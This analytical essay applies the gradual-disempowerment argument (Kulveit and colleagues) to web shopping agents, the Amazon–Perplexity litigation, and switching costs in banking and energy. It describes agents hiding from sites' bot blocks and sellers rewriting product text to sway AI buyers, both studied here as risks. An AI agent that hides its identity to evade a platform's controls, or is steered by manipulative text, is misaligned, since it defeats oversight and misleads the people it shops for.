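# Switching costs, licensing and physical limits on how far web automation generalizes

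## What human feedback is and what could keep it in place

Human feedback is how people's choices, refusals and complaints change what a market or an institution does. A bakery that sells stale bread loses customers until it sells fresher bread or closes. A government that depends on taxes has a reason, though not always a sufficient one, to keep taxpayers working and prevent revolts. Neither has to be kind for this to work, as long as each needs something that people can withhold.

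Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work, purchases and consent, and that this pressure weakens as AI replaces people. The paper first circulated in January 2025 and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. In its account, firms, ministries and households each adopt software that does some job better or more cheaply, and the institutions around them come to need people less, without anyone having to seize power. Much of the earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk dealt with a sudden takeover by a hostile system. Decoupling here means that an activity comes to depend less on human feedback.

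### The steps of the argument

Laid out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Large institutions currently serve human preferences reasonably well.
2. They do so through two channels. One is deliberate control, such as voting and consumer choice. The other is dependence: an institution that runs on human participation tends to look after the participants, whether or not anyone intends it.
3. AI increasingly takes over human labour and thinking in the economy, in culture and in the state.
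4. Both channels then weaken.
5. Where institutions already reward results that people dislike, AI pursues those rewards more effectively and widens the gap.
6. Losses in one area spread to others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and changes in culture and politics alter the economy in turn.
7. People end up with a loss of influence that they cannot in practice reverse, which the paper counts as an existential catastrophe.

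The paper takes as premises its claims about how well institutions work today, what keeps them working, how far AI will replace people, bad incentives, and spillover between areas. The weakening of both channels is an inference, and it follows only if dependence really has the effects the paper attributes to it. Concluding that the weakening is irreversible also requires assuming that nothing counteracts it strongly enough along the way.

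Someone who thinks institutions already serve most people badly can reject the opening premise and still accept much of the rest, since the argument requires only that people have some influence to lose. The claim about dependence matters more to the argument and is harder to check, because no large society has run without human labour. Retired people are a partial test. They do little paid work yet fare tolerably in most rich democracies, where they also vote in large numbers. Their case suggests that deliberate control, such as voting, can substitute for dependence, at least while most other people still work, but it is weak evidence about a society in which hardly anyone does.

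People who lose their jobs to software keep the right to vote, so it isn't obvious why deliberate control would weaken. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes one mechanism, for a future in which AI matches people across most intellectual work. Institutions begin to treat human deliberation as slow and expensive compared with software, and they cut it back. People then get less practice at judging the questions involved, so they become less able to contest the answers, and more delegation looks sensible. Eventually citizens still have their votes and officials their formal authority, but they no longer have the power to decide. This is a proposed causal chain with no measured trend behind it, and any link might fail. For example, a parliament might value debate for reasons unrelated to speed. The end state is familiar on a small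 scale, though, in committees that approve whatever their staff put in front of them.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses "feedback" in its engineering sense, where positive feedback reinforces a change and negative feedback damps it. Jedlička's main objection is that Kulveit and colleagues count only loops that reinforce the danger, and so depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that in real societies people organise both against a technology and in its defence, countries adopt it at different speeds, and some users grow attached to it while others recoil when they feel it closing in on them. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door and people still decide whether to walk through.

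This seems right about what the argument leaves out, but it doesn't refute the argument. Jedlička offers the historical parallels as illustrations, and they make opposition likely without showing whether it would be strong enough. Opposition also depends on people still being needed, which is the point in dispute. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and a boycott hurts a seller who needs the boycotters' money. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about dependence, resistance gets weaker the longer people wait.

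The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises two other objections. One is that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people want. The essay argues that human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control might be the worse mistake. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats every loss of influence as a harm, but it doesn't explain how people would notice and correct a system that had stopped serving them, which is most of what feedback is for.

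The essay's other objection is that people could deal with such problems as they emerge. Perhaps they could, if they still have the means to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes by which AI might cause a civilisational disaster, says that extensive delegation may reduce human influence if dependence grows and the practical options for contesting or replacing the systems disappear. One can check case by case whether those options exist, without first settling what AI will do to civilisation.

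### Why the web looks like an early case

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, towards a goal someone has set. It faces very few barriers on the web. It doesn't need a body to read a page or pay for shoes. An email address is often enough to open an account, switching shops takes a click, and nobody needs a licence to set a price or write a review.

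The web is also vulnerable as a channel for human feedback, because website owners learn about people mostly from clicks, searches, purchases and ratings, and software can produce all of these. If shopping agents come to make a large share of a shop's purchases, an owner who adjusts the page to raise sales will be adjusting it to suit the agents. A misleading photograph that would have annoyed human customers may not reduce sales, and a pleasant design may not increase them. The owner can stop responding to people without deciding to ignore them, because agents' purchases have displaced many of theirs in the sales data.

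A purchase can be automated without being decoupled from human preferences. An agent that buys only fair-trade coffee because its owner told it to passes the owner's preference on to the seller, perhaps more faithfully than a hurried shopper would. Decoupling starts when the owner gives a vague goal, accepts whatever arrives and stops checking. Many cases will be mixed for some time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real-world use of AI assistants can disempower their users, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. Such teams include a human by definition, so we can infer very little from a human's presence alone about who is making the decisions.

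Away from the web, agents run into barriers. A barrier, which economists would call a friction, is any cost, rule or physical fact that slows the replacement of people by software. Six of them matter most here:

- Switching costs are the money, time and risk that a customer bears in moving from one supplier to another, such as a bank or an energy company.
- An occupational licence is legal permission without which a person may not do a certain kind of work, such as prescribing medicine.
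- Employment contracts, with the law around them, create firing costs: what an employer must pay or risk in order to dismiss a worker, including severance, notice and lawsuits.
- Identity checks tie an action to one legally identified person, often through an electronic ID, a digital credential that its holder uses to log in and sign.
- Physical work and delivery need hands, vehicles or machines, which an agent has to hire or control before it can stock a shelf or bring a parcel to a door.
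- Legal responsibility attaches decisions to somebody who can answer for them, through liability (the legal duty to pay for harm) and often through sign-off, a named person's formal approval of a decision, whoever or whatever prepared it.

A barrier that delays software does not automatically help the people behind it. Even if these barriers together keep AI's spread slow, as some people expect institutions to do, the offline world is not necessarily safe, even for a while.

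### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two basic responses available to people who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state. They can exit, for example by going to another shop, resigning from a job or emigrating. Or they can use voice, which means staying and trying to change things by complaining, arguing, voting or protesting. Loyalty affects which of the two they choose.

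A firm learns less from exit than from voice. Klein (1980), in *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, looking back at Hirschman's book ten years on, points out that exit can be ambiguous because the firm sees that customers have left but may not know why. With voice, customers tell the firm what is wrong. Voice also denies the firm the easy option of letting its most demanding customers leave and carrying on as before with the rest. The two options in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, replacing a system and contesting it, closely resemble exit and voice, and barriers affect them very differently.

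A licensing rule can require a person to take part in a decision and give that person a say in it. If the law says that only a pharmacist may approve a prescription, someone with training has to look at it, or at least has the chance to, and can refuse. A switching cost makes leaving harder without requiring anyone's involvement in decisions, so a bank can replace its helpline with a poor chatbot and keep most of the customers who hate it. The same switching cost may also slow automation, because a new bank run almost entirely by software will struggle to win customers away from the old one. Customers then see slower automation but still lose some of their influence.

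Hirschman's own work shows that making it easier to leave is not always better. In one of the book's examples, a state school gets worse, and the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools. The school loses the parents who could have said what was wrong. Had leaving been harder, they might have stayed and pushed for improvements. A barrier to exit can therefore make complaints more frequent, but it can also make them easier to ignore, because a complaint has more force when the person making it might leave. Exit and voice sometimes reinforce each other, as in East Germany in 1989, when the growing number of people leaving the country helped prompt protests by those who wanted to stay.

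How a switching cost affects human influence therefore depends on what other means of influence the captive customers have. They may do quite well if they have a regulator who reads complaints or a seat on the board, but probably not if they have only a web form. AI agents complicate both leaving and complaining. An agent that moves its owner's savings to a better account makes leaving easy. An agent that writes complaints makes complaining easy too, but if the company answers with its own software, many of those complaints could go unheard by any person.

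### Three questions for every barrier

Each barrier therefore needs separate answers to three questions: how much does it slow automation, does it let a person's judgement change the outcome, and who or what could remove it?

Slowness is the easiest to observe, in days of delay, in money or in the number of jobs still done by people. Testing for influence means asking whether the result would have been different if the person had judged differently, and whether they had the time, information and standing to do so. A person can judge well and still fail this test. *Who's in Charge?* makes a similar distinction for individuals, who may see the world accurately, know what matters and act on it, and still live in circumstances that go against their values.

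A barrier could be removed in at least three ways. Agents can weaken it by doing the tedious part, such as filling in forms. Companies can work around it, for instance by hiring one licensed person to approve work that used to occupy twenty. Lawmakers can repeal or suspend it, sometimes through a regulatory sandbox, in which a government lifts chosen rules for a company for a limited time to test a product.

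Software can draft the deed for a house sale in seconds, but the buyer and seller then have to wait for an appointment with a notary, which adds perhaps a few days. What else the notary does depends on the country. An American notary typically checks the signer's identity and witnesses the signature. That can stop a forgery or a sale under obvious duress, but the notary has no say over the price or the terms. A German notary reads the deed aloud to both parties and has to explain what it commits them to, so a buyer who hears an alarming clause can still ask for a change or withdraw.

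The notary requirement is also easier to weaken than to abolish. A lender could comply with it by employing a notary to stamp documents all day, giving each one only a few seconds of attention. Most American states already let notaries work by video, which removes the travel but keeps the notary. A legislature could go further and accept an electronic ID in place of the appointment. American house buyers would then mostly lose a delay and a check against fraud, while German buyers would also lose a conversation with the notary in which they might have changed their minds.

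## The web: shopping agents and Amazon's attempt to block one

Buying a kettle online needs no appointment, unlike a house sale, which may have to wait for a notary. Several companies now offer software that will shop online for the customer. One is Perplexity, a startup best known for its AI search engine. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to keep its shopping agent off Amazon's site. The case produced the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may lawfully use online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

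### What the agent does inside a customer's account

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's computer, like Chrome. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Perplexity released Comet in July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month and opened it to everyone that October. The browser includes an AI agent, the Assistant, which the user switches on by clicking a tab in the corner of the window.

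Suppose a user who has already logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant for a quiet kettle under $40. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page, or a copy of its code, and sends it encrypted to Perplexity's servers. The servers work out the next step, such as typing a search or opening a product, and send back an instruction. The Assistant carries it out in the browser, captures the new page, and repeats the process until the kettle is in the basket or ordered.

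Amazon's customers usually keep a card and a delivery address in their accounts, which makes the last step easy. Perplexity told reporters that login details stay on the user's device and never reach its servers, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025).

*Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, from PPC Land, reports that in November 2024 Amazon found an earlier Perplexity feature, Buy with Pro, placing orders through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity itself managed. Perplexity agreed to stop until the two companies reached terms. In its later warning letter, Amazon (2025) complained that customers could have trouble returning goods bought this way because the account wasn't theirs. Comet moved the purchase into the customer's own account, where returns are simpler, and this design later mattered a great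 deal in court.

### Why shopping is cheap to automate

Buying a kettle online takes no licence and no body, and Amazon's warehouses and drivers handle the delivery whoever or whatever clicked the button.

Mistakes are also easy to undo until the moment of payment. An agent that opens the wrong product can go back, and it can take the wrong kettle out of the basket. Each attempt takes a few seconds and a little computing, so even unreliable software can become useful by trying again until something works. A robot can't undo dropping a real kettle. After payment, the shopping agent's mistakes are harder to fix too, because someone has to pack the kettle up and send it back.

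Searching widely is also far easier for an agent than for a person. Someone buying a kettle might look at three shops and give up, but an agent could open thirty, read the reviews in each and compare delivery dates while its user does something else. That could increase competition between shops, and a single purchase can now generate many more page visits.

### From warning letters to an injunction

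Amazon wanted to know when an AI agent was visiting its store so that it could block the agent. Browsers send websites a short label called a user-agent string, which a company can use to disclose that an AI agent is in control. Perplexity chose not to do this, so the Assistant's visits looked like those of an ordinary customer.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in its store. Amazon detected the Assistant there in August 2025 and tried to block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the label to get around the block. On 31 October, Amazon formally demanded that Perplexity stop. It sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

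Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor and protect its advertising. Amazon did have a commercial interest in limiting competition, since it was developing its own shopping agents, including Buy For Me, which purchases from other brands inside Amazon's app. Perplexity also had a commercial interest in appealing to users' rights, since it had a browser to promote. Neither company's motive matters much to whether the Assistant's visits were lawful.

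On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant until the court decides the case. She had called the matter a close call at the hearing. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had collected there, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

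Chesney relied on a 2016 decision about Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. Power kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court held Power liable even though its users had given permission. By the same logic, a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's.

Perplexity asked Chesney to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the order proved wrong, but she refused, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. Perplexity appealed at once. The appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the matter, so the ban never took effect, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out.

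### Why the user "accesses" the shop

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. The opinion, published on FindLaw as *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, centres on the meaning of "access". The anti-hacking law punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. It also lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Chesney had concentrated on authorisation, because customers had allowed the Assistant to act for them but Amazon had objected. The appeal judges instead asked who had accessed Amazon's computers.

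The judges began with the word "whoever" in the statute, which they read as meaning a person or a company. They held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person", so only Perplexity or the customer could be the one accessing Amazon's computers. An earlier Supreme Court decision had defined access as entering a computer system, so the judges traced how the data moves. Amazon's servers send a page to the customer's browser, which sends a picture of it to Perplexity. Perplexity returns an instruction, and the browser makes the next request to Amazon. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the judges concluded that the customer enters Amazon's computers with the help of a tool.

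Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the shop's website. Amazon answered that Safari doesn't navigate the site on its own, whereas the Assistant acts on directions from Perplexity's servers. This seems a fair point about who does the shopping. The judges accepted that existing cases were a poor fit. In Power Ventures, the court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and considered only whether it had permission. Another case involved a browser extension that passively recorded what its users saw on Facebook, and the Assistant does more than that.

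The judges therefore also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied because the same words in the statute define both a crime and a ground for suing. Another problem with Amazon's reading was that customers who had asked Perplexity to buy something might be accomplices in breaking into Amazon's computers.

The court said it was not creating a general legal regime for AI agents, that Perplexity might still be liable in other ways, and that different facts about Perplexity's control of the Assistant could change the outcome. One such fact could be where the browser runs. Some agents use a browser in their maker's data centre, so the maker's own computers connect to the shop, and the argument based on the data's route would be much weaker for them.

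The ruling also doesn't depend on how much the customer decides. One customer might read every product page alongside the Assistant and reject two kettles before choosing a third, while another might type "get me a kettle" and leave the choice to the Assistant. The court's reasoning would treat both as having accessed Amazon.

### What remains open to Amazon

Later in August, Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set terms for agents entering their secure systems, as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reported. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continued because the appeal had concerned only the temporary ban.

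The appeal judges had said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

Amazon's terms are an agreement with the shopper, though, not with the maker of an agent. Amazon could presumably close the accounts of customers who send agents, but it would be turning away people who want to buy from it. It may also be able to hold Perplexity to its 2024 promise to stop, if a court treats that promise as binding.

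At a hearing on 20 November, Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended suit. The judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had then removed parts of the complaint but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. Amazon could still win at trial, and until then it can try to block agents by technical means without a judge's permission.

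### Bots, agents and purchases

In June 2026, Cloudflare, which sits between millions of websites and their visitors to speed up pages and stop attacks, put bots' share of the web page requests it handles at 57.5%. That figure leaves out a lot, so it doesn't show that people have become a minority on the web.

Cloudflare's figure for bot traffic covers only sites that use Cloudflare, and it counts requests, not time or money spent. "Bot" also includes many programs that aren't AI agents, such as those that index pages for search engines or check that a site still works. Even among AI bots, shopping and similar errands were a small part of the traffic in the summer of 2025. Cloudflare attributed around 80% of AI crawling to collecting training data, and only 2 or 3% to fetching pages because a user had asked for something. The share from user requests has probably grown since.

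Counting requests can overstate or understate agents' share of purchases. If an agent opens thirty pages to buy a kettle and a person opens three, the agent produces ten times the traffic for the same sale. But an agent that works inside an ordinary browser may look like a person and be counted as one.

A working paper by OpenAI's economists, cited in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), put shopping-related queries at around 50 million a day. These include questions such as how much running shoes cost, and many of the people asking presumably bought nothing, or bought the shoes themselves in a shop. Purchases would be a better measure, but companies publish much less about them.

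TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* states that consumers still rarely buy through agents and mainly use them to research products before deciding for themselves. This is a journalist's assessment, not a count, but it fits the lack of sales figures from companies that would have good reason to publicize large ones. If it is right, people still make the final choice in most online shopping, although software may have drawn up the shortlist.

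### The signal in a shopper's attention

When Amazon sued, Perplexity said Amazon objected because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. The jibe came from a defendant, but Amazon does have advertising revenue at stake. Sellers pay it to place their products prominently in search results, which brings in nearly $20 billion a quarter, according to Digiday's *Amazon's auction trial puts agentic advertising's trust problem in focus*. Perplexity's agent does not show its user the sponsored products that a person browsing the shop would see.

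When an agent shops for someone, Amazon loses the chance to sell that person's attention, and it also loses information about how they shop. A shop can record much of what a human shopper does, such as scrolling past one advert, clicking on another, hesitating over a photograph or giving up. After an agent's visit, the shop still has the order, and perhaps later a return or a complaint, but it has no record of what the customer noticed, liked or found annoying.

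This may be an improvement for customers. Previously, someone who liked Amazon's prices but disliked its adverts had to put up with the adverts or shop elsewhere. An agent lets them avoid the adverts and still shop at Amazon, and if enough customers did this, Amazon would have a strong reason to change how it makes money. But Amazon told reporters that agents bypass its personalised recommendations and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Some customers, though not all, will miss those recommendations.

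If agents' purchases do come to shape the shop's pages, it matters a good deal how agents choose.

### How shopping agents choose

Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to test how AI models choose products. They gave each model a shopping task and a page of products, from which it picked one. Between trials they randomly changed each product's position, price, rating and number of reviews, and whether it carried a "sponsored" tag or an endorsement from the shop. Because the changes were random, a difference in how often a model picked a product could be attributed to the change rather than to some hidden quality of the product.

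The models mostly responded to price, ratings and reviews in the right direction, but some responded much more strongly than others. They also had biases that don't serve the buyer. All of them favoured the top row of the page, but different models preferred different columns, so moving a product sideways could raise or lower its sales depending on which model was shopping. The models also penalised products tagged as sponsored and favoured those the shop endorsed.

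The researchers then tested how sellers could respond. They had a second AI agent rewrite a product's description to appeal to AI buyers, and small changes in wording could bring substantial gains in market share, even though the product stayed the same. Clever wording can also win human customers, but some of them will be disappointed when the parcel arrives and will avoid the seller next time, whereas an agent learns from that disappointment only if somebody tells it.

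A later version of the paper reports that models often concentrated their choices on a few products and ignored others entirely, and that updating a model could change which products it chose most. Human shoppers also have favourites, but millions of them don't normally change their preferences overnight, as agents running the same model could after an update.

These trials used 2025 models in an artificial shop, where the purchases affected no real customers. Newer models may be less influenced by a product's position, and detailed instructions from the owner leave less room for such quirks. Still, the experiment lends some support to a point that Amazon argued badly in court, that the Assistant might not select the best price, delivery method or product. The appeal judges found Amazon's statements on this to be weak evidence of harm to the company, partly because customers had chosen to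 use the Assistant and might not blame Amazon for the Assistant's mistakes. Those customers could still end up with a worse product and never find out that there was a better one.

### Logins, bot blocking and payment approval

Even here, an agent meets some barriers, and the first is usually a login. A password is meant to show that the account's owner is present, but Comet's Assistant works in a browser where the owner has already logged in, so the password hardly slows it. Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026, keeps users' passwords in secure storage and, according to Meta, can use them without seeing them. Either way, the owner gives permission once, and after that the login doesn't affect what the agent buys. Most shops also let people buy as guests, without logging in.

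Bot blocking is a bigger obstacle. The mildest form is robots.txt, a public file in which a website names software agents and states which pages each may read. On 22 September 2026, Amazon's file barred 99 named agents from the entire site, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). Muse was not among them, because Meta had published no name for it that Amazon could list. Even a listed agent can ignore the file, since compliance is voluntary. Muse drives a real browser, and Meta's engineers had written that its visits would appear as the user's own activity.

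Amazon managed to block Muse anyway. It had first asked Meta to leave its shop out of Muse, but Meta declined. From the evening of 20 September, people who sent Muse to the shop got a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the terms they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in Amazon's view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

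Amazon's staff spent many hours building tools to detect and stop Comet, and each change to an agent can require more work. These blocks do slow automation, and for now they leave a person to look at the products and choose. But Amazon decides which agents to block, and it has its own agents to promote. If it signed a deal with Meta, the block would end for Muse's users, and customers would have no say in that decision. Meanwhile, shoppers who want an agent's help lose some choice, which is one reason the appeal judges gave for thinking the injunction would harm the public.

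Payment approval comes closer to protecting the customer's judgement. Muse can pay with a card number generated for a single purchase, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. This limits what a thief could do with the number, but doesn't require the customer to look at anything. European banking rules make customers confirm many online card payments, for example in their bank's app, with exceptions for some small amounts. Confirming takes a few seconds and lets a customer who sees an unexpected price refuse.

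How much control this gives the customer depends mostly on what the screen shows. A bank's request typically shows the amount and the name of the shop, so a customer can notice that a kettle costs $400 but can't tell whether it is any good. An agent's maker could show the product, the seller and two alternatives before asking for approval. It could just as easily ask customers to approve a spending limit in advance, which many would find more convenient. But a customer who approves $300 a month for groceries agrees only to the amount, and may not see which groceries the agent chose until they are delivered.

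## Switching costs: moving a savings account or an energy contract

A household chooses its groceries every week, with or without an agent, but its savings account and energy contract continue until someone ends them. Banks and energy companies make a good deal of money from customers who do nothing, and the effort of leaving is one reason those customers stay.

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces switching costs to investments that a customer has made with one seller and would have to repeat with another. The investment may be money, but it is often time, such as an afternoon spent on forms or the weeks needed to get used to new software.

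### Low prices first, higher prices later

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) sets out the simplest model of how firms set prices when customers face switching costs. Two identical firms compete for one customer, who buys once in each of two periods. Supplying the customer costs a firm c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing firms costs the customer s. In the second period the rival can't profitably charge less than c₂, so the customer's current firm can charge just under c₂ + s without losing the sale. Both firms anticipate this profit and compete for it by cutting the first-period price to c₁ − s, which is below cost.

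Suppose a year's energy costs £1,000 to supply and switching costs the customer £100. The customer pays £900 in the first year and £1,100 in the second. If an agent cuts the switching cost to £5, the prices become £995 and £1,005. The total is £2,000 either way, because the first-year discount equals the second-year overcharge. If markets worked like this, easier switching would not save customers any money.

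Klemperer thinks switching costs usually leave customers worse off. Established firms tend to focus on charging their own customers more, and compete less for their rivals' customers. Customers who expect to be stuck with a firm also think about what it will charge later, so a price cut today wins fewer of them and firms have less reason to offer one. When Klemperer wrote this, the evidence that switching costs raise profits was thin and came mainly from a few laboratory experiments.

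The discount and the overcharge can also go to different people. Someone who switches every year gets a discount every year, while someone who stays for ten years gets it only in the first year and pays the higher price for the other nine. In 2018 the British competition authority found such "loyalty penalties" in cash savings, mobile phones, broadband, home insurance and mortgages, according to the UK government's *Tackling the loyalty penalty in the retail energy market*. Easier switching would probably help loyal customers most, partly at the expense of people who now chase introductory offers.

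Switching costs don't completely shut out a new bank run by software. An old bank that offers everyone the same terms may prefer to profit from its existing customers rather than bid for new ones, which Klemperer calls the "fat-cat" effect. A new bank can then compete for people who don't have a bank, such as students. The software-run bank could get started quite easily but take many years to become large.

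### Six kinds of cost

"Switching cost" covers several kinds of trouble, and an agent can help with some much more than others:

- Search is the work of finding out what other suppliers offer. Economists usually treat it separately, since first-time customers bear it too, but it also keeps people where they are. An agent can do nearly all of it.
- Paperwork includes closing one account, opening another and redirecting payments. A customer who changes their mind has to do it again to go back. An agent can do most of it if the suppliers let it.
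- Exit fees are what a contract charges for leaving early. An agent can't abolish them, but it can wait until they lapse.
- Learning means getting used to a new app or a new kind of bill. An agent that operates the app for its owner removes much of this cost.
- Lost history matters when the old supplier knows something useful. A bank that has watched ten years of salary payments arrive may lend more readily than a bank that has seen none.
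- Contacts who stay behind make it costly to leave a messaging service, however easy it is to join another. An agent can't make them move.

Switching also has a psychological cost. Farrell and Klemperer cite research showing that people come to prefer products they have already chosen, and an agent might not change that preference.

### When it pays to move savings

A saver whose bank pays 1% interest would earn an extra $30 a year on each $1,000 moved to an equally safe bank that pays 4%. If the saver values the time and trouble of moving at $180, a year's extra interest outweighs it only on a balance above $6,000. If an agent does the work and leaves the saver with $5 worth of effort, that threshold falls to about $167.

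A gap of 3 percentage points is realistic. In June 2025 the average American savings account paid 0.38%, while the best online accounts paid over 4%, according to McKinsey's *The end of inertia*. The one-year horizon is stricter than necessary, because a saver who expects the gap to last three years would recover the $180 on any balance above $2,000.

These switching costs also limit how far a bank can set its interest rate below its rivals' before it becomes worthwhile for a customer to leave. For a customer with $6,000 and a switching cost of $180, the limit is 3 percentage points. Once switching costs only $5, the limit falls to about 0.08 points, at least for customers who have an agent and use it.

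Effort can't be the whole explanation, though. Someone with $50,000 in the worse account gives up $1,500 a year, which is a lot to lose to avoid filling in forms. McKinsey suggests that most customers don't notice what rate they get, or care more about having everything at one convenient bank. Estimates of the total cost of leaving a bank vary widely. Farrell and Klemperer cite Kim and colleagues' figure of about 4% of the loan for Norwegian borrowers, and Shy's range of 0 to 11% of the average balance for Finnish accounts. Both methods assume that customers ignore the future effects of their choices, so the figures are rough.

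### Ofgem's letters

Energy offers better evidence because the British regulator, Ofgem, ran experiments in which somebody else did most of the work of switching. The five randomised trials took place in 2018 and 2019 with customers who had been on a default tariff for at least three years (Ofgem, 2019). Default tariffs usually cost more than the alternatives, yet about half of British customers were on one.

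Each customer in the main groups received three letters over seven weeks. The first told them that they were on one of the most expensive kinds of deal and that a better offer was coming. Unless they opted out, their supplier then passed their tariff and energy use to Energyhelpline, a price comparison service, which had held an auction among suppliers for an exclusive tariff. The second letter named that tariff and gave the customer's own projected saving. The third was a reminder with a deadline. Customers could switch by phone or online by giving only their name and postcode.

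In the second and third trials, another group got similar letters that gave the saving available on the open market but named no exclusive tariff. Control groups got no letters beyond the ones their suppliers had to send anyway. The shares of customers who asked to switch were:

| Trial | No extra letters | Letters naming an exclusive tariff | Letters without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.6% | 26.9% | not tested |
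| Second | 3.5% | 24% | 17.5% |
| Third | 4.5% | 29.5% | 24.5% |
| Tariff from a small or medium supplier | 4% | 19% | not tested |
| Second attempt, six months after the first trial | 2% | 14% | not tested |

The first trial had 55,000 participants. The second and third had 105,000 each, although errors in the supplier's data and changes in eligibility reduced the second to about 74,000. In the first trial, 26.9% of customers switched when the letters carried their own supplier's name, compared with 15% when they carried Ofgem's. Interviews suggested that people were more likely to open a letter from their supplier, and were surprised to find it recommending a rival.

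People who switched in the first trial saved at least £261 a year each, according to the BBC's *Energy switch trial brings savings*. Almost a quarter of those who switched through Energyhelpline were over 75, according to Ofgem's *Eight times as many people get a better deal*. In the last big trial, 71% of people who switched through Energyhelpline did so by phone (Ofgem's *Record numbers of people save money*). Many of these people would probably never have set up software to switch for them.

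Besides saving customers effort, the letters showed them how much they were overpaying and gave them a deadline, so the trials can't show how much of the effect came from saving effort. But in an earlier Ofgem trial, a letter that only listed three cheaper tariffs had a modest effect, which suggests that saving customers effort mattered. Even so, at least seven in ten customers in every trial did not switch. Some no doubt had good reasons, and others may have set the letters aside.

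### Services that switched people automatically

Customers who received Ofgem's letters still had to make a call or visit a website. Several British companies removed that step with automatic switching services, which they launched before today's AI agents existed. According to Kubiak (2017), Flipper charged £25 a year, searched the market every quarter and moved its members when it found a saving of at least £50 after exit fees.

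Switchcraft charges customers nothing and earns commission from the suppliers they move to, though it promises in *Pay less for energy* that it never favours one supplier over another. According to its *We've helped people save millions on their bills*, it emails customers about a planned move and goes ahead unless they say no. It normally moves people on fixed deals during the last 49 days of the deal, when they can leave without an exit fee.

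These services never accounted for much of the market. The British consumer organisation Which? (2020) found that only 2% of people who switched had used one, and warned that the services didn't necessarily choose the cheapest deal or a supplier with good service. The largest, Look After My Bills, said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it had over half a million members.

Then, in 2021, wholesale energy prices rose sharply. Small suppliers went bust and others withdrew their cheap tariffs, so customers could still leave a supplier as easily as before but had no cheaper one to move to. Flipper closed that September (Energy Live News' *Energy switching service exits the market* (2021)), saying it could no longer offer the savings its members expected. According to Utility Week's *Autoswitching service ceases trading*, 18,000 of its customers were with suppliers that had failed and had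 to be moved to new companies through the regulator's emergency process. Several big comparison websites also stopped comparing energy deals.

Cheaper deals have since come back, but about two-thirds of homes were still on standard variable tariffs in January 2026 (Casalis, *How to switch your energy*, 2026). At the time, a typical household would pay £1,758 a year under the government's price cap, £1,647 on a fixed deal with no exit fee, or £1,593 on a fixed deal with a £100 exit fee (Which?, *Revealed*, 2026). The fixed deal with the exit fee was only £54 a year cheaper than the one without, so a household that expected to find something better within the year might be wiser to choose the deal without the fee. A switching service has to make that judgement for its customers or ask them to make it.

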